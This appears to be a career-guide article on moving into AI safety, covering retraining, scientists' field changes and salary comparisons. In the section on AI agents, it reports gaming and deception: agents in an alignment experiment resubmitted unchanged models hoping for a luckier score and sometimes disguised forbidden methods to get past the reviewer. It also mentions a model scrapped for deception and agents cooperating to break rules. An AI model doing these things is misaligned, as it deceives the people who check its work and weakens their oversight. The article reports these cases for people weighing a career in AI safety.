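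*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) found that the return to training for workers whose jobs AI can partly do rose from about $900 a quarter before 2020 to $2,900 in 2022–2024. The paper attributes the increase mainly to moves into occupations less exposed to AI. In an earlier version, which covered 1.6 million training spells, people who aimed for AI-intensive work had a 29% lower return on average. But the people in the sample were very different from mid-career professionals. The most common AI-exposed occupations were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, according to the Harvard Gazette (2025).

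*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026) analyzed more than 23 million records from the main US training program and found that a significant share of participants returned to their previous field. For a clerk, that may mean the program failed, but a lawyer who tries machine learning and goes back to law can still work on AI safety as a lawyer. This is why the fallback in the worked example is realistic for some professions.

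### How long it takes to learn the context

The worked example assumes an experienced person can learn the context in three months. Some advocates of recruiting such people think a week of reading and a weekend workshop would be enough. Several practitioners interviewed in 2026 said it would take weeks. A manager at a think tank that works on dozens of subjects estimated two to three weeks for a good program manager.

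Critics reply that newcomers who learn that quickly gain only a shallow understanding. People who run training programs for generalists say that it can take months to learn enough for the field's core work, and that many newcomers never do. They argue that a program manager at a small organization makes strategic decisions almost every week, and tends to make the wrong ones without a good understanding of the field.

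Part of this disagreement is about what counts as context. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, gergo (2025) includes the field's vocabulary, history, and well-known books and people, as well as how each organization expects its work to reduce risk. Someone could learn the vocabulary in a few evenings. But gergo notes that many organizations have never published their reasoning about how their work reduces risk, and some haven't written it down. A newcomer can learn this unpublished reasoning only by talking to the people who work there.

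Not all employers care about the whole list. David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, told gergo that he doesn't need applicants to know the field's vocabulary. He wants them to have thought seriously about the risks and to believe that advanced AI may come fairly soon. He said his approach might be unusual.

Whether to retrain or use existing expertise depends on the job. gergo expects AI safety context to matter less in operations, communications, information security, the governance of computing hardware, and experimental technical research. He expects it to matter more in fieldbuilding, broad strategy, theoretical research, management, and fundraising from donors within the field.

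The advocates are probably right about accountants and security engineers, whose mistakes tend to show up quickly, in a failed audit or a successful break-in, and who don't decide what the organization should work on. The critics are probably right about grantmakers and fellowship directors, who can make bad choices for years before anyone notices. Communications is harder to classify than gergo's list suggests, because arranging interviews takes little context but deciding how to describe an uncertain research finding takes a lot.

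Jobs with the same title can require different amounts of retraining. One program manager may handle a course's budget, staff and deadlines while an expert writes the material, and another may decide what the course teaches. Before accepting an estimate that they need only a few weeks of retraining, applicants should ask which decisions they would make alone and how soon a colleague would notice a bad one.

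Davidson argues that technical generalists can start with a broad, shallow understanding, go deeper where the work requires it, and rely on experts for the rest. That works only if the experts have time, and the field's overworked senior researchers often don't.

If learning the context for a leadership job takes a year instead of three months, the break-even point in the worked example falls from 3.6 years to 2.3. The lower figure overstates the case for retraining, because a new researcher also has to learn context and much of the learning can happen after starting work. Someone hired to run payroll, for example, can spend a year learning how people in the field think before moving to a job that requires that knowledge.

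### How AI agents change what is worth learning

A newly retrained researcher would most likely run experiments on someone else's research agenda. Employers told MATS in late 2025 that they wanted people who could do this quickly. But most of the technical organizations expected AI to handle more of this work within two years, and expected people who could start new lines of research to become more valuable. Someone who began 18 months of retraining in December 2026 would finish in mid-2028, after those two years had passed.

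Chen and colleagues' experiment shows how much of this work AI agents can already do. It covered ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves against its developers' intentions, such as deceiving users or telling them what they want to hear. For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to read the research literature, propose ways to retrain a small model, run the training and read one another's results. A separate program scored each method and rejected any that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

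The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the computing power used for training, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six researchers' ideas closed 20% on average. The best human idea came much closer to the agents' best method, which outperformed it by 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

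A second result, which matters more to someone deciding whether to retrain, is that starting from a researcher's idea did not improve the agents' results. Chen and colleagues gave agents such an idea in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30. The experiment suggests that the ability to propose one more method for a well-defined problem is losing value. It doesn't show that human research is useless, because all the agents had read the same published research.

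In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had agents look for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The agents closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers after 800 cumulative hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

In both experiments, people decided what to measure and agents then tried to improve the score. Chen and colleagues propose the same division of work, in which a person chooses or builds the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine the best ones. The agents can't do their part when no test exists, as with a new kind of failure or one too rare to have been noticed. Progress is also slower when a failure appears only after an AI has worked on something for days, because each experiment takes so long.

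People also need to know when a good score is misleading. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but sometimes it disguised a forbidden method to get it past the reviewer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that when research has no reliable score, automating it could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents weren't trying to sabotage the research.

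For someone choosing what to study, this makes it less valuable to memorize methods or practice routine training code, and more valuable to learn to design tests, find the flaw in an impressive result and give agents clear instructions. An auditor or a trial lawyer may already be good at finding flaws, but would still need enough technical knowledge to understand how a result could go wrong.

MATS's interviewees noted that experienced engineers direct AI coding tools better than juniors do. A lawyer who learns to program with these tools won't recognize bad design as well as an engineer would, and may accept code that only looks correct. This is a reason for engineers to apply their existing judgment to AI safety, and for other professionals to be careful about competing with them.

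AI tools could also make retraining faster. If they halved the preparation time in the worked example to nine months, the break-even point would fall from 3.6 years to about 1.6. But the same tools could reduce what a retrained researcher adds each year, which would raise the break-even point again. Nobody knows which effect will be larger, so a long course in skills that AI agents are quickly acquiring is risky.

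### Testing the choice with one project

Successif, a nonprofit that advises mid-career and senior professionals on moving into AI safety, warns that study can become "productive procrastination." Over more than 400 advising sessions, its advisers saw people spend too much time on courses because studying felt safer than applying, meeting people or showing their work. Many also believed they had to become technical experts before they could apply. Successif sees only people who ask for advice, so its experience doesn't show how common this is.

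A small project is a quick way to find out whether more study is necessary. It should take two to four weeks of evenings, have a fixed deadline and produce something that a person in the field can judge. The applicant should find that reviewer before starting, because a deadline is much harder to postpone when someone is waiting for the work.

The project should resemble the job. Someone considering research could reproduce a result from a recent paper, one of the projects Successif suggests. A security engineer could try several prompt injection attacks on an AI agent in a closed test environment and report which defenses failed. A lawyer could explain how a company might satisfy a clause on AI testing from a real bill without making its model safer. A manager could plan a hiring round for a small organization that needs one.

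A public essay may not be the best project for a generalist, though it is an easy one to choose. Ben West, who was looking to hire generalists, commented on the post *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026) that he shared its author's doubts about advice to write publicly. A budget or hiring plan that an organization uses is closer to the work a generalist would be hired to do.

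The reviewer should be someone who does the kind of work the applicant wants to do. The applicant should ask "What would you have to redo before using this?" rather than whether the project is good, because people tend to be polite about a stranger's work. If the reviewer would change only details, the applicant should start applying. If the work is competent but answers an unimportant question, the applicant probably needs more context. Technical errors show which subject the applicant needs to study. Someone who disliked every evening of the project has learned after only a few weeks that they don't enjoy the work.

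Doing poorly on one project is stronger evidence against retraining than doing well is for it. Some employers told MATS that even a three-month fellowship project was often too short to show whether a researcher could work independently. Someone who does well should therefore spend another two or three months on a harder project before giving up a salary for a year and a half to retrain.

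## How established scientists redirect their research to AI safety

Scientists who run their own research groups can move into AI safety without changing jobs. A professor, for example, can have the next doctoral student study how AI models deceive people. Other scientists take leave from their university, join an AI company or a government institute, switch teams within a company, or found an organization. Established scientists have experience supervising researchers, which employers told MATS was scarce, but few have supervised safety research.

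Most of the evidence about these moves comes from scientists who wrote about their own. They tend to be well known and glad they moved. Scientists who try AI safety, for example during a sabbatical, and then return to their original field have little reason to write about it.

### Redirecting a university group

Redirecting a research group puts the scientist's job at little risk, but it is slow. New students can start on safety at once, while a student three years into a doctorate needs to finish their existing project, and a grant for one subject rarely pays for another. The group may work on both the old and new subjects for five years or more.

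Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had spent his career studying how machines make decisions. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Stuart Russell*, he recalls writing game-playing programs and working on metareasoning, in which a program decides which of many possible moves to examine. According to O'Reilly's *Stuart Russell*, he held a visiting chair in Paris from 2012 to 2014.

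The article *AI and Uncertainty* dates Stuart Russell's change of direction to a Paris Metro ride in the winter of 2014. He was on his way to choir practice, listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, when he decided that AI should support moments like that one. Nobody can write down a fixed objective that covers such moments, so he came to think that a machine should start out unsure what people want and learn it from what they do. De Quetteville, who interviewed him, reports that Russell concluded the whole field had made a dangerous mistake. Russell had already asked in his 1995 textbook what would happen if AI research succeeded, so Paris may have given him time to take an old worry seriously.

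Russell kept his professorship when he launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* records a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. That averages $1.1 million a year, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million Russell expected to spend in the first year. He had about $2.1 million from other funders, but most of it was already committed, and he did not plan to announce a center without substantial new money. Open Philanthropy considered him more focused on the risks than any comparably senior academic it knew of, so his grant is a poor guide to the support a less famous professor would get.

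CHAI (2022) describes a center with branches at Michigan and Cornell that aims to keep AI under human control even when it makes better decisions than people. Its researchers turned Russell's idea into "assistance games", mathematical models in which a machine must help a person while still working out what that person wants. CHAI also trained people who went on to work elsewhere, including Rohin Shah, who now recruits for Google DeepMind's safety team.

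After ten years of this work, Russell is still not confident. The Information interviewed him in autumn 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a model because tests had shown it to be deceptive. The interview's title, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, states his view.

### Taking a leave

A leave of absence lets a tenured professor try safety research and return to the same job if it goes badly. Scott Aaronson, who studies quantum computing theory at the University of Texas at Austin, joined OpenAI on leave in 2022. He had known the arguments about AI risk for more than a decade, but thought nobody could make much progress without experiments or a mathematical theory to show them when they were wrong. By 2022 researchers could run experiments on capable language models, and OpenAI invited him to look for theoretical foundations for AI safety.

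Aaronson announced a one-year leave on his blog and later extended it to two years. He gave up research time but kept his post and his group, working mostly from Austin and continuing to supervise his students.

Aaronson's best-known result from those years is a way to watermark AI-written text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, p, and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In his scheme, a secret key and the preceding words generate a number, r, between 0 and 1 for each candidate word. The model then picks the word with the highest value of r^(1/p). Every word still comes up as often as before, so readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can recompute r for each chosen word and see that the values are unusually high.

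Aaronson's watermarking method uses pseudorandomness, a standard subject in theoretical computer science, so he did not have to start over as a beginner. The method is more useful against cheating and propaganda than against loss of control over AI, and rewording the text defeats it. OpenAI built a prototype but did not release it during his leave. Visiting scientists usually have no say in whether the host uses their work. Aaronson returned to Austin in 2024.

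### Joining a government institute or switching teams in a company

Geoffrey Irving was already a safety researcher at DeepMind when he left in December 2023 to become a research director at the UK AI Security Institute. The move changed his kind of work more than his subject. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls that he first spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to use. Later he spent about 80% of his advisory time helping teams across the institute, with a focus on catastrophic risks. Within days of arriving, he was checking the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety promises by AI companies. He found that technical research at the institute influenced policy unusually directly, though he notes much of this happens out of public view.

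Irving had expected to set technical research aside because he believed most of the safety work he cared about needed an AI company's models and computing power. He now calls that belief "a bad take" and blames it partly on having worked inside one. He is leaving the institute for family reasons and will start a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area to study alignment.

Alex Irpan had worked on robotics at Google for eight years when he moved to Google DeepMind's safety team in 2024. He wanted a change, he cared more about how agents choose actions than about robot hardware, and he thought useful software agents would arrive before useful robots. He also put the chance of AI causing a catastrophe at around 2%, which he considered high enough to work on. Earlier safety research had struck him as too theoretical to matter, but by 2024 the field had more of the experimental work he was good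 at.

Irpan gave up his standing as one of the robotics team's most senior members, and some of the advantage that comes from specializing. He had enough savings and security to cope if the move failed, and said it might not be permanent. In 2025 he was the lead author of a paper on consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to a question the same way even when someone adds flattery or a trick meant to get around its rules. Moving to a safety team within the same company is among the least risky ways to change subject, but it is open only to people whose employer already has such a team.

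Bengio (2026), in an open letter published by Transformer, argues that scientists who put safety first should leave the leading AI companies. He thinks their safety work does too little to slow a dangerous race, because it can conflict with getting the next model ready to ship. He grants that employees have information and resources that outsiders lack. He is recruiting for his own nonprofit, which gives him an interest in the advice.

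Irving found more worthwhile research outside the companies than he had expected, which supports part of Bengio's case. But he still thinks some experiments are easiest inside a company, such as those that need full access to the internals of the most capable models. So for someone like Irpan, the choice depends on whether the research needs that access and whether the company would act on an unwelcome result.

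### Leaving academia and founding an organization

Adam Shai spent more than a decade working toward a professorship in neuroscience before he left to do AI safety research full time. He worried about whether he could succeed in another field and support his family, and found it hard to stop thinking of himself as a neuroscientist. He later wished he had listened sooner to Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who had suggested the move. Another neuroscientist who made the same change in 2015 had trouble explaining it to friends and family.

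Shai later co-founded Simplex, a research organization, with the physicist Paul Riechers. In 2024 they and their colleagues trained small language models on sequences generated by a process with hidden states. Inside the models they found a geometric map of how likely each hidden state was at each point in a sequence, although nobody had trained the models to produce one. Neuroscientists similarly study how brain activity represents the world, so some of Shai's expertise still applied. But he had given up the career he had trained for and had no tenured post to return to.

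Yoshua Bengio is a professor at the Université de Montréal who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. In 2019 he read a draft of Stuart Russell's book on AI risk and accepted the argument intellectually, but he did not change his research. He explains in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that he still thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away.

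Yoshua Bengio changed his mind about the risks of AI over the winter after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. At first he looked for its mistakes, but within a month or two he was impressed by its command of language. He had also spent two years working on a method that might supply the deliberate reasoning such models lacked. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. After reading the safety literature, he concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

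Bengio is harder on himself in his 2026 letter than in his 2023 essay, saying that motivated reasoning had let him continue work he loved. People often reinterpret their past decisions, so the essay is probably the better guide to what he thought at the time. In both, he gives ChatGPT as the trigger. A good argument was not enough for him, and he acted only when he saw what the technology could do.

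In March 2025 Yoshua Bengio stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the AI institute he had founded, because its administrative duties were hard to combine with safety research. He kept his professorship, and Mila (2025) announced that he would remain an adviser and continue to supervise dozens of graduate students. In the same week he also handed over his directorship at IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, according to its *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025).

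Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero that June. In *Introducing LawZero*, he describes its plan for a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. Given some statements about the world, it would estimate the probability that another statement is true. A company could use it to check an AI agent's actions before they are carried out. The Scientist AI would estimate how likely each proposed action was to cause harm, and the company's system would block the action if the risk was too high.

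LawZero started with $30 million, which Bengio expected to pay for about 18 months of basic research, according to Axios' *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety* (2025). In September 2026, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (LawZero, 2026). *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reports that the money will help open a Berlin office and set up a computing partnership in Canada.

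LawZero has also produced a formal safety case for its design, as Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) reported in July. Such an argument depends on its assumptions, and it can't show that the system will work when it has to judge a very capable agent. In January, Bengio told Fortune (2026) that his research had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. Russell, after ten years at CHAI, sounds much less optimistic.

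### Warning the public is a different job

Geoffrey Hinton shared the Turing Award with Bengio for work on neural networks. In May 2023, aged 75, he left Google so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on the company. He gave interviews and lectures rather than starting a safety laboratory or a new line of experiments, and became one of the best-known people to warn that AI could escape human control.

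Such warnings can influence other scientists. Bengio's 2023 essay draws on a talk that Hinton gave in Cambridge that May. Hinton argued that AI as intelligent as a person would soon surpass people, because computers can copy what they have learned to one another at enormous speed, whereas human speech carries about 39 bits a second. But engineers can't learn from a warning how to build a safer system, and few scientists are famous enough to follow Hinton's route.

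Bengio does both research and public advocacy. He signed an open letter in 2023 calling for caution about more powerful models, and in autumn 2026 he briefed the UN Security Council on recent AI incidents. This advocacy took time away from research, though it may also have helped LawZero win government money. The topics a scientist's students and staff are studying are better evidence of a change in research direction than how often the scientist appears in the news.

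### How much changing subject costs a researcher

The largest study of the question is *The pivot penalty in research*, which Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues published in Nature in 2025. They analyzed about 26 million scientific papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million US patents. To measure how far a researcher had moved, they compared the mix of journals a paper cited with the mix in the researcher's earlier work, and scored the difference from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). They then checked whether the paper was among the most-cited 5% in its field and year.

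About 7% of the papers closest to a researcher's earlier work ranked in the top 5% by citations for their field and year, compared with about 2% of the most distant ones. This decline, called the "pivot penalty", appeared in nearly all fields and at all career stages, and has grown over the past five decades.

People might change subject because their old work is going badly, which could produce the same pattern. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at researchers whom outside events had prompted to change areas. Some had built on a paper that was later retracted, and others turned to COVID-19 in 2020. Researchers in both groups had less impact the further they moved.

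The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review of an earlier version of the paper, praised the data but called for more attention to the benefits of changing subject. The evaluator also suggested other explanations, such as later rewards or changes in what journals want to publish, and criticized the choice to measure distance by journals. A deep learning researcher who turns to AI safety may go on citing the same conferences and so score as having hardly moved, whereas a neuroscientist who made the same move would score as having gone a long way.

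The COVID-19 result is the closest comparison with AI safety, since everyone who studied the disease in early 2020 was new to it. Papers on COVID-19 attracted far more citations than other papers, but those by researchers from more distant fields did worse than other COVID-19 papers. If AI safety is similar, newcomers from distant fields can benefit from arriving early but still do less well than those from neighboring fields.

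AI safety research in 2026 is more established than COVID-19 research was in early 2020. Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016, and some people have worked on alignment for over twenty years. A scientist who joins now can be among the first only in some areas, such as the study of how large groups of AI agents behave together.

Citations are also a poor measure of what someone adds to AI safety. Researchers post some influential work on web forums, where citation databases miss much of it, and a company may act on a result that few papers cite. In a small field, a newcomer's paper may answer a question that nobody else would have studied. The pivot penalty is evidence that distant moves make good work harder, but it is weaker evidence that such moves are mistakes.

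*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studies how much money it takes to persuade scientists to change direction. It uses data on how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) offered grants for research on particular topics. The data cover 2002 to 2009, according to the science advocacy group ACSH. Myers measured how far a scientist was from a topic by checking how many of the terms in the call for applications also appeared in the scientist's published abstracts.

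Scientists mostly applied to calls that were close to their existing work, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions*. According to an abstract of Myers's 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a funder had to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to get a scientist to shift their research by one standard deviation, which the draft called a small difference. The abstract of the 2020 paper gives no figure and says only that even a small change takes a substantial amount of money. It adds that the cost may be more than offset because the scientists who pursue targeted grants are more productive.

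Myers's $1 million figure comes from biomedical scientists who could usually find money for the work they were already doing, and he measured who responded to money, so the figure can't be applied directly to AI safety. Russell, Bengio and Irpan moved mainly because their beliefs or interests had changed. Someone who already wants to change subject doesn't need four times the funding, though they may need some money to replace what they lose. His results are more useful to funders. If AI safety is like biomedicine, a large new grant program will mostly attract machine learning researchers whose work is already close to it. To attract biologists or economists, funders may have to convince them that the problem is important, as well as pay them.

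### Students, grants and tenure

A professor's move to AI safety also affects their doctoral students, who picked a supervisor for the old subject and will look for jobs in it. A professor who stops reading that subject's literature becomes less useful to them. Most professors can let current students finish in the old subject and recruit only new ones for safety, as long as they tell applicants about the change. A professor who moves to a company has to find the students another supervisor or negotiate time to advise them. Aaronson and Bengio both continued to supervise students.

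A gap between grants is a more urgent problem. Tham (2020) found that NIH-funded laboratories that had to wait for a renewal cut spending by more than 20% in an average month over the two years around the delay, and by more than 90% at the lowest point. Most of the reduction came from payments to employees, and laboratories with other grants could avoid some of it. Tham did not study changes of subject, but a professor whose old grant lapses before a safety grant arrives would face the same gap. Postdocs and technicians could lose their jobs, so it is safer to secure the new grant first.

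Tenure makes it less risky to try a new field. A tenured professor can publish little for two years while learning a subject, but an assistant professor may face a tenure committee in the middle of that period. The committee will usually ask specialists in the old field to judge the work, and they may not know how to evaluate a paper on AI deception. If the pivot penalty applies, the new papers will also attract fewer citations while the committee is counting them. An assistant professor could wait for tenure, or choose a safety question that the department would recognize as part of its own field.

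### Losing standing among former peers

Bengio found the change in his views painful because he had built his career and identity on the belief that his work was good for society. He also strongly disagreed with colleagues whose intelligence and values he respected. In his 2023 essay, he asked both sides to allow for their own biases and warned against dismissing the risks as science fiction.

A prestigious scientist who founds an institute and later hands it over to work on AI safety can't assume that the institute will make the same shift. Hugo Larochelle, who later became permanent scientific director of Mila, which Bengio founded, is "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but thinks businesses are ready to adopt it widely, according to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*. Bengio praised the appointment, so there was no rift between them.

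Bengio is also a poor guide to how much standing other scientists will lose. He had a Turing Award, and governments asked for his advice. A chemist with a good but ordinary reputation may stop receiving invitations to review papers and speak at chemistry conferences. If the move fails, winning those invitations back will take time.

### Access to models and computing

University laboratories cannot train models that compete with those of AI companies. Transformer estimates that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialized chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, said that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. But some company employees report having little more access than academics, so a scientist should ask what access a particular job provides.

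Much safety research needs less computing than AI companies use. A laboratory can retrain small open models, as the AI agents did in Chen and colleagues' experiment, test a commercial model by sending it questions over the internet, or work on theory, as Aaronson did. Some experiments need more computing than a department normally owns, but far less than a company has. For example, Open Philanthropy gave Berkeley $2,587,634 over three years, or about $860,000 a year, to buy computing for Jacob Steinhardt's laboratory. A scientist who plans such experiments should include computing in the first grant application, because funders may assume that the university provides it.

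Scientists who join a company for access to its models often lose some freedom to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked papers for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than rigor. Researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. Before signing, a scientist can ask which of the team's papers the company has held back in the past year and who made the decision.

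### Why academics and safety researchers distrust each other

AI safety developed largely outside universities. Many of its early ideas came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute 25 years ago, and much of the field's money comes from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Krueger says that until recently most academics considered the field "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion.

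Some complaints are about research habits. Language researchers told Transformer that newcomers who study the inner workings of AI models ignore mainstream conferences and rediscover known methods. LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers publish, has also hosted confident claims with little evidence. Krueger wrote that these claims led some established academics to see the forum's users as ignorant and overconfident.

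Safety researchers have their own complaints about academia. When Krueger asked those working outside universities why they did not publish in academic venues, they said that they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, did not know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy.

Those who favor speed argue that AI changes faster than journals can publish. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. Someone who expects AI to match human abilities within two years may see little point in spending part of that time on formatting and revisions. Reviews can also be poor. Computer science reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many of them have had ChatGPT do their reviews that a leading conference has condemned the practice.

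Supporters of peer review worry that a small group of friends and colleagues will miss its own mistakes. Transformer describes a 2025 paper that compares research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. The paper argues that in both cases, researchers who hoped or feared to find something were likely to read too much into ambiguous behavior. It treats scheming as a serious risk and calls for stricter standards for that reason. The events of July 2026 have since shown that AI agents can cooperate to break rules outside a laboratory, so the fear had some basis, though this does not make the evidence from a weak experiment any stronger.

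Some findings need to be shared faster than others. If a researcher discovers a way to make a widely used model help with a cyberattack, its developer needs to know that day, and a review three months later would be useless. A claim that models have hidden goals could shape laws for years, so it should wait until skeptical outsiders have checked it for mistakes. Researchers can often get both speed and review by posting a paper online immediately and then submitting it to a conference.

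Established scientists know how to write for reviewers, and their former colleagues may read an AI safety paper from them that they would ignore from a stranger. They can also ask someone who doubts the risks of AI to criticize an experiment before it starts, when the design is still easy to improve.

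## Calculating the pay cut and the savings needed

Some people who move into AI safety take a large pay cut, and others get a raise. Whether a household can afford the move depends on the change in total compensation (salary, bonus, shares, pension and other benefits) and on the household's runway, the number of months it can cover its spending without the applicant's salary.

### What AI safety employers pay

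AI companies pay the most once shares are included. Advertised salaries for Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* and OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* go up to $500,000 in San Francisco, plus shares. OpenAI looks for a PhD or equivalent research experience. Anthropic wants significant engineering experience but only some familiarity with safety research, which makes its job more accessible to people from other professions. For the same job in London, Anthropic has offered £250,000 to £270,000 plus shares.

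Salaries at US nonprofits vary more than outsiders might expect. METR (2026) pays its technical staff about as much in salary as the AI companies do, and will pay much more for exceptional researchers. One of its cloud infrastructure posts requires eight years of cloud experience and lists familiarity with AI safety as nice to have. METR's *Platform Engineer, Application Security* requires seven years in security or software and pays even more. Transluce's *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* listing offers similar salaries to METR's. FAR.AI's *Senior Research Engineer* is open to software engineers who want to move into safety research, but pays about half as much as METR. Gray Swan, an AI security company in Pittsburgh, has advertised for a *Senior Software Engineer* at a similar salary to FAR.AI's.

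In Britain, Apollo Research's *Research Scientist/Engineer (Evaluations)* role includes shares, which an ordinary charity could not offer. The AI Security Institute's September 2026 advertisement for its *Misuse Red Team* splits pay into a civil service base salary and a technical allowance. At Level 5, the middle of its five grades, the base is £61,620 and the allowance is £43,380 to £53,380.

The closest American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST. NIST (2025) advertised a job there paying $120,579 to $195,200, and NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026) listed a slightly higher range. But NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the center's new name, showed that no teams were hiring at the end of September 2026.

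Job advertisements from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, give some idea of academic pay. The institute has advertised a permanent research post at £96,000 to £115,000 and, in July 2026, a fixed-term senior research associate post at £54,612 to £58,482.

| Employer and post | Advertised annual pay | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment, San Francisco | $350,000–$500,000 | Yes |
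| OpenAI, alignment, San Francisco | $295,000–$500,000 | Yes |
| METR, application security | $328,000–$579,000 | No |
| METR, technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 | No |
| METR, cloud infrastructure | $285,548–$428,581 | No |
| Transluce, researcher or engineer | $250,000–$500,000 | No |
| FAR.AI, senior research engineer | $150,000–$250,000 | No |
| Gray Swan, senior software engineer | $180,000–$220,000 | Not stated |
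| NIST, frontier assessment | $121,785–$197,200 | No |
| Anthropic, alignment, London | £250,000–£270,000 | Yes |
| Apollo Research, evaluations, London | £100,000–£200,000 | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute, Levels 3 to 7 | £65,000–£145,000 | No |
| Alan Turing Institute, permanent research post | £96,000–£115,000 | No |

Tax filings show what US nonprofits actually paid, but they can be out of date. METR's filing for 2024, published in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, lists about $268,000 for its best-paid person, including money from a related organization. METR's lowest advertised salary for technical staff in 2026 is higher than that. At Redwood Research, the chief scientist earned about $315,000 and the chief executive about $272,000 in both 2023 and 2024, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*.

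The filings are more useful for policy and management jobs. METR paid its chief operating officer $230,384 in 2024, and a member of its policy staff received about $252,000 in total from METR and the related organization. Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc* lists pay of $321,000 for the center's executive director and $213,000 for its policy lead. Filings name officers and the best-paid employees, so most generalists probably earn less.

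### Who loses, who breaks even and who gains

Lawyers at large firms usually lose the most. Many big US firms follow a common pay scale, under which an eighth-year associate earned $435,000 before bonus in 2025. The Center for AI Safety's policy lead earned less than half that, and a law partner who took that job would lose far more than an associate. In London, the largest firms paid newly qualified solicitors about £150,000 in 2025, slightly more than the AI Security Institute's highest salary. Senior consultants are in a similar position, since a partner at a large consultancy can earn several times what a nonprofit pays its chief operating officer.

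For engineers at big technology firms, the size of the pay cut depends on their shares, which can be a large part of what they earn. METR describes its pay in a general listing as "competitive with Bay Area tech roles (excluding equity)". A hypothetical engineer might receive $437,000 a year, made up of a $230,000 salary, a $35,000 bonus, $160,000 in shares and $12,000 in employer pension contributions. At the bottom of METR's range, the same engineer would receive a salary of $285,548 and up to $22,844 in retirement contributions, which METR matches up to 8% of salary, according to its *Careers* page. Even with the full match, total compensation would fall by 29%, although salary would rise by 24%.

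The same engineer would break even at METR on a salary just over $410,000, within the advertised range. At FAR.AI, a $200,000 salary would cut the engineer's pay by more than half. At Anthropic or OpenAI the engineer could well earn more, though shares in a private company are hard to sell and nobody knows what they will be worth.

Civil servants, academics and charity staff are the most likely to earn more after moving. A British official who earns £61,620 and has the technical skills for a Level 5 post would receive at least £43,380 more at the AI Security Institute. A policy official might not get that increase, because the allowance is for technical expertise. A US federal employee who moves to NIST will often earn about the same, because the top of NIST's range is also the legal limit for most federal salaries. A university researcher on £55,000 would earn more at almost any employer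 in the table.

Career changers should use the bottom of a pay range in these comparisons. *Research Scientist, AISI*, an earlier advertisement from the AI Security Institute, says new entrants should expect the minimum of their pay band. An engineer with fifteen years' experience but no research record might also start at a lower grade, Level 4 (£85,000 to £95,000) instead of Level 6 (£125,000 to £135,000).

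### What salary comparisons miss

The loss of unvested shares is easy to count twice. Employees usually receive shares that vest, or become theirs, in installments over several years, and they lose any unvested shares when they leave. If the engineer in the example has three years left on a grant that pays $160,000 a year, leaving forfeits $480,000. The comparison already includes this loss as $160,000 a year, so it should not be subtracted again. Resigning a week before a vesting date or the annual bonus could still cost tens of thousands of dollars.

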